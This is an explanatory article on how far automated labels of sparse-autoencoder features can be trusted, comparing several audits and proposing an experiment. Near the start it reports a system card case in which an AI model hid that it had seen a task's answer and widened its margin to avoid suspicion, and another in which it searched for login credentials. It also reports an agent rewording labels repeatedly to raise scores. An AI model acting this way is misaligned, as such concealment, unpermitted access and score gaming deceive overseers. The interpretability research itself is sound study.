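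That argument works only if the features control deception and roleplay, and don't merely fire on texts about them. Suppressing the features might instead make the model less likely to give a standard denial, whether or not the denial is true. Settling this would take more than the labels; it would take evidence that the same features change how honest the model is on questions with known answers.

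### Feature labels in a system card

Developers now use labelled features as evidence about their own models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an earlier version that accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database search. It submitted the answer without disclosing that it had seen it, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features related to strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did this.

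The model wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so the case for a cover-up doesn't depend on those labels. The same passage also covers the model's reasoning that it had seen the answer unintentionally. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded this explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse, and that conclusion depends much more on labels, because the evidence is that features labelled as rationalising theft and "just following orders" were active at the time. Such features might fire on any text in which someone explains away a transgression, sincerely or not. The system card does show each feature's top activating texts and promoted tokens, so readers have more evidence than the label alone.

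Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic steered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a case where the model had searched for login credentials on the computer it was using. Turning the feature down made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often judged the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, turning it up made the bad action more common at first, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused.

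Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. The ten emotion-related directions most similar to the feature were all negative, such as "disgusted", but this is modest support because even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. If the explanation is right, the label is accurate, but someone who sees the feature fire can't tell whether the model is about to run the risky code or refuse to.

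The results of testing what a feature does may also become outdated when the model is trained further. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A feature could therefore keep firing on the same texts and keep its label while its effect on the model's behaviour changed.

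## How often labels fail, and whether the labeller or the feature is at fault

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. When Parkhamchuk and Payne audited 50 labels, they found only two that were false (4%), but 19 (38%) that fell short in some way. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, had Claude Haiku 4.5 label them through EleutherAI's pipeline, and judged the results by hand, with a human-written label for comparison. To pass, a label had to:

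- account for most of the feature's activations
- hold up on edge cases and weaker activations
- have clear boundaries
- fit into one or two brief sentences
- mention any clear effect on the model's output

| Reason for failing | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, though the feature is really about the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too wordy | 3 |
| False | 2 |

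The two false labels were the ones about "short substrings" and the preposition "on". Someone who only wants to know when a feature fires might count just those two and the seven with the wrong breadth, for a failure rate of 18%. The seven output failures were hard to avoid, because the pipeline doesn't show the explainer which tokens a feature promotes. With only 50 labels, the true overall failure rate for this SAE could be from about 26% to 52%, even if the first 50 features are typical.

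### Careful labels with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne also compared three ways of labelling 27 features. Interpretability researchers carefully wrote one set of labels after testing prompts and steering the model. An AI agent with similar tools wrote a second set, and the standard pipeline generated a third. The table gives each method's average score and the number of features for which it had the best label.

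| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |

The researchers' low scores are probably due more to the scorer than to their labels. For the "so far" feature, the short label scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's longer label, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every text that fits the short label also fits the long one, so a scorer that applied both correctly would recognise at least as many activating texts with the long label. It could lose points only on inactive texts that contain "thus far" or "to date". If the inactive texts were chosen at random, few would contain either phrase, so most of the 38-point gap must come from the scorer misapplying the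 expert's label. The label's wording may have caused these errors, because it described which token activates the feature ("so" as part of "so far"), while detection involves judging whole passages.

A high score also makes it easy to overlook what the short label leaves out. If 5% of the activating texts contained only "thus far" or "to date", the label would miss all of them and still score 97.5%.

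Another expert label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, although it had done well in manual tests. Guessing would score about 50%, so the scorer seems to have misread this label too. A third expert label, which described a feature as anticipating a next token related to applications, scored 55%. The pipeline's description of the input scored 85.5%, because detection doesn't measure how well a label describes a feature's effect.

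Parkhamchuk and Payne also blame the scorer, but they suggest that each feature has a ceiling on how well any label can score, and that the quality of the SAE may set it. To support this, they grouped the features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token. The best of the three labels scored 91.6% on average where that share was at least half, and 76.7% where it was under a tenth.

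They call this weak evidence, and each of those groups had only five features. A feature that fires on many different words could also have a simple description, such as "animals", but be harder to score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and the pipeline, so better labels than the pipeline's were possible, unless the script's higher scores came only from noise.

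### Sorting 16,384 features by cause of failure

Kim and colleagues tried to separate failures of the explainer from failures of the SAE. They had three experts use their system, DECODE, to sort all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B into five categories. For each feature they inspected, the experts could see 20 texts that activated it, drawn from four ranges of activation strength, along with labels from three explainers and the labels' scores. Each expert worked for about two hours, and a classifier trained on that expert's judgements sorted the remaining features.

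| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy feature, with no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Labels missed a pattern in the words' form | under 1% | 7% | 5% |
| Labels missed a pattern in context | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

On these figures, explainers caused only 10% to 16% of the failures, and noisy features caused nearly all the rest. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would help more than improving the explainer's prompt.

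The percentages are much less certain than the number of features suggests. The experts gave a final category by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features, so the classifiers assigned more than 99% of the categories. To check the results, one of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 categorised the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. Neither saw the experts' answers, but the author read the model's reasons before choosing a final category.

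Kim and colleagues compared the experts' categories with this reference set using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule based only on scores | 0.36 |
| One expert's session, including the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert's manual judgements alone | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert's classifier alone | 0.23–0.29 |
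| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The combined figure of 0.62 applies to manual judgements, because the three experts had between them judged all 233 features by hand. It is little guide to the accuracy of the classifiers, which produced nearly all of the 45–51%. The classifiers may do better on the whole SAE than on this set, since the system was designed to show the experts many ambiguous features.

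The experts' sessions recovered 67% to 87% of the features marked noisy in the reference set, but only 55% to 75% of those marked well explained. If this bias holds across the SAE, the real share of well-explained features is probably higher than reported.

The system's default cut-off may also have affected the split. The system automatically failed features whose average label score was below the cut-off, although an expert could later reverse this. Kim and colleagues set the default at 0.35 partly to keep the passing and failing groups roughly equal, so a result near 50% is less informative than it looks.

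Whether a feature counts as "noisy" also depends on what an expert could find in 20 texts. One expert first rejected the label "missing" for feature 10361, then noticed that the texts included phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. Kim and colleagues treat this as anchoring, meaning that the label had influenced the expert's reading. But the expert may have found a real pattern on the second attempt, and the experts couldn't enter new text to check. DECODE has no category for polysemantic or output-related features, so some of them were probably classed as noisy.

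The rule based only on scores passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified just 10%. That is a good reason not to filter labels with it, but the rule was lenient, because it used the same cut-off of 0.35 and guessing alone scores about 0.5. A stricter cut-off would have passed fewer noisy features, and probably fewer good ones.

### Poor labels among 100 disagreements

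Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to label features of Llama 3.1 8B from the features' directions alone. They used Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers, and GPT-4.1 mini judged how closely each new label matched. The team then examined 100 new labels that the judge had given the lowest possible score and looked for the cause of each disagreement:

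- In 43.5% of cases, Neuronpedia's label was ambiguous or wrong.
- In about 27%, the trained model had made a mistake.
- In 18%, the feature fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, which left too few examples to describe it well.
- In 11%, the judge was wrong to reject the new label.

One of these features fires on "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labelled it as technical terms for computational processes, while the trained model labelled it as comparisons and contrasts.

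The 43.5% figure covers only cases where the two labels completely disagreed, so it is not the share of all Neuronpedia labels that are bad. If the judge gave the lowest score to 10% of all new labels, for example, this method would have found bad Neuronpedia labels for about 4% of features. It could miss many others, because the trained model learned from Neuronpedia's labels, and when it repeats one of their mistakes, the two labels agree.

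In some of the 100 cases, the audit shows that a better label existed and that a model could find it. The trained models also did slightly better on simulation than the Neuronpedia labels they were trained on, with an average correlation of about 0.45 compared with 0.43. Some errors in the original labels may therefore be random, and training on thousands of labels may average them out.

### Separating bad descriptions from bad features

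Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each label four scores instead of a single pass or fail:

- **Clarity:** A language model writes texts that fit the label. The score is |2 × AUC − 1|, where the AUC compares these texts with random ones.
- **Responsiveness:** A language model rates ordinary texts for whether they fit the label. The score uses the same formula to compare activations on texts that fit with activations on texts that don't.
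- **Purity:** Using the same ratings, this measures how far the strongest activations are limited to texts that fit the label.
- **Faithfulness:** This measures how much changing the feature's activation can increase the share of the model's output that fits the label.

Clarity and purity together can help locate the fault.

| Clarity | Purity | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The feature is coherent, but the label is too imprecise |
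| High | Low | The label names one of several meanings |
| Low | Low | The label is wrong, or the feature has no coherent meaning |

Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. One of these features responds to "under someone's belt", but the labeller called it "belt". The strongest activations fit that label, but most sentences about belts don't activate the feature. The labeller is at fault here, because a good label clearly exists.

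A Llama 3.1 8B neuron shows the opposite pattern. Transluce's label for it concerned names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". The label did well on clarity but had almost no purity, because the neuron also fires on some code and on the word "is" in certain contexts.

When both scores are low, FADE can't distinguish a wrong label from an incoherent feature, and the dispute over whether the labeller or the feature is at fault depends on these cases. Puri and colleagues stress that the scores measure how well a description fits a feature, not the feature itself. They attribute many very low purity scores in an SAE with 65,000 features to inaccurate Neuronpedia labels.

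They also tested the effect of changing the labelling process or the SAE. Each comparison used 1,000 randomly chosen features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Change | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| From Neuronpedia's labels to the team's own | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| From Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o as explainer | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.35 → 0.73 |
| From 5 to 50 activating texts | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
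| From 16,000 to 65,000 features in the SAE | 0.57 → 0.46 | 0.69 → 0.66 |

The first three rows are evidence that the labeller is at fault, though most of the gain from better explainers came from replacing very small ones. Llama 3.3 70B already reached a clarity of 0.54. The last row compares different SAEs using the same labelling method. Puri and colleagues suggest that a wider SAE divides concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate label is more likely to miss the feature's concept. Such features would be harder to describe but could still have a short, accurate description.

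### Why the rates are not comparable

| Audit | Sample | Judge | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | First 50 features of one SAE | The researchers | Misses any of five criteria | 38% |
| Kim and colleagues | All 16,384 features of one SAE | Three experts, then classifiers | Not well explained by three explainers' labels | 49–55% |
| Li and colleagues | 100 complete disagreements between two labels | Human reading | Original label ambiguous or wrong | 43.5% |
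| Puri and colleagues | 1,000 random features per comparison | GPT-4o mini | No cut-off | Scores only |

Different audits could classify the same feature differently. Parkhamchuk and Payne would count a feature best described by the tokens it promotes as a labelling failure, but an expert using DECODE might well call it noisy and blame the SAE. An accurate label of 89 words fails Parkhamchuk and Payne's test, while DECODE doesn't assess readability. Under DECODE, the "sta" feature that skips "state" is a fault of the SAE, although its label looked accurate. Huang and colleagues' 2023 audit of neuron labels used different measures again, average precision and recall.

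All these audits also count every feature equally, but some features are far more active than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* defines a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation of all features on an input. Across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, although ten features are only 0.06% of the features in an SAE with 16,384. The paper also found that the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable. Someone who looks up the features active on a particular sentence will therefore probably see bad labels more often than someone who browses features at random.

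### The case against the labeller

People who blame the labeller think most features have a short, true description, which the labeller misses because it is too weak, is given too little evidence or never tests its ideas. Han and colleagues criticise methods that write a label in a single pass for never testing their ideas.

The clearest support comes from giving the same features to different labellers. *SAEExplainer* compares Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, with labels from two stronger models and from the paper's own trained model. The table shows how often texts written from the labels activated the feature, for two layers of each model.

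| Labels from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 21%, 28% | 34%, 28% | 38%, 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40%, 49% | 56%, 50% | 44%, 19% |
| GPT-5 | 39%, 49% | 54%, 47% | 35%, 19% |
| SAEExplainer | 46%, 55% | 58%, 52% | 54%, 27% |

The stronger explainers nearly doubled the success rate for Gemma 2 9B without any change to the features, and the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B was almost as large. Many of the default labels were therefore worse than they needed to be. In one layer of Gemma 2 27B, however, GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini.

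Even the best labels failed between 42% and 73% of the test. Not all of these failures can be blamed on the features, because a feature that depends on a long passage may not activate on a short test sentence, even if its label is right. The comparison also somewhat favours SAEExplainer, because its training rewarded labels whose texts activated the feature, and a label that is too narrow can do well on such a test.

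Evidence that agents write better labels is weaker. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent revise a first label for up to four rounds and ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four revisions and five equally good labels, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. It would be fairer to compare only the first and final labels.

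Some individual corrections are still convincing. One initial label said the feature responds to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responds to informal French. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also corrected some of the pipeline's errors, although its average score was no higher than the pipeline's. It often didn't use its testing tools and reworded labels to raise their scores, in one case 45 times in a row for a gain of about two percentage points.

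### The case against the features

The opposing view is that many features have no short, true description, because they are polysemantic, have arbitrary exceptions or follow no pattern at all. DECODE supports this most directly, but its category of noisy features depends on people failing to find a pattern. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent couldn't settle on a single meaning for one feature because it seemed to fit both code with equations and technical writing about science. They also report that when revision didn't improve on the first label, the feature was typically polysemantic or poorly defined, but that judgement is also based on failed attempts to describe the feature.

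Tests that don't use labels avoid this problem. In the sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues, 6% of the features with high label scores fired on at most half of the new texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but most of the features it tested did well. Research on absorption shows more precisely how an SAE can produce arbitrary exceptions.

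Tian and colleagues left out most of the SAE's features, some of which could be among the worst, so the 6% isn't an estimate of how many features are at fault overall. A feature with two unrelated meanings could also pass if the new texts imitated both.

Their results also include some evidence that the feature is not always at fault. Some features had high sensitivity but low label scores, and when the researchers read the examples, most of these features looked interpretable. They attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation.

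The disagreement is partly about what "short" means. With no length limit, a label could list every word and context that activates a feature. The label for the "don't stop" and "can't stop" feature needs only a few extra words, but a label for a feature that activates on words starting with "s" might need to list 50 exceptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne would fail a label that long, even if it were perfectly accurate.

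Current evidence suggests that the labeller causes a large share of the bad labels in public databases, since better labellers improve so many of them. Nobody has yet measured how many of the rest are due to the features.

### An experiment to separate the two views

An experiment could measure that remainder by mixing real SAE features with artificial ones whose correct descriptions the researchers know. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of this kind, *FIND*, from functions that resemble parts of neural networks, some with added noise or exceptions. They found that an agent could sometimes work out a function's structure by testing it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the more realistic option of compiling simple programs into a network's weights so that the network has a known explanation.

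The experiment could work as follows:

1. Draw 200 real features at random, including rare and dense ones, and add 200 artificial features with known descriptions of at most 20 words. Some of the artificial features should have two meanings, depend on context or skip a few words.
2. Have the standard pipeline label all 400.
3. Give strong agents and human experts much more time to find the best label of up to 20 words. They can run any text through the model but don't know which features are artificial.
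4. Test every label on new ordinary text and on near misses, and calculate its precision and recall. People should check a sample of the scorer's decisions.
5. Repeat the search with limits of 10, 40 and 80 words.

If the long search finds an accurate label where the pipeline didn't, the labeller was at fault. If it finds none, the feature may be at fault, and we can judge how confident to be from how often the search succeeds on the artificial features. Suppose that half of the real features have an accurate short description, and that the search finds 95% of those that exist. When the search fails, the chance that it missed one is about 5% (0.025 / 0.525). If the search finds only 60%, that chance rises to about 29% (0.2 / 0.7), and a failed search is much weaker evidence that the feature is at fault. This method works only if the artificial features are about as hard to describe as real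 ones.

Researchers could also use the artificial features to test the scorer. If it gives a low score to a description known to be correct, as it probably did with "so far", "thus far" and "to date", then neither the labeller nor the feature is at fault. Repeating the search with different word limits would show how many of the remaining failures happen only because the label has to be short.

The cost seems manageable. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so 100 attempts at each of the 400 features would come to roughly $16,000 to $68,000, plus the experts' time.
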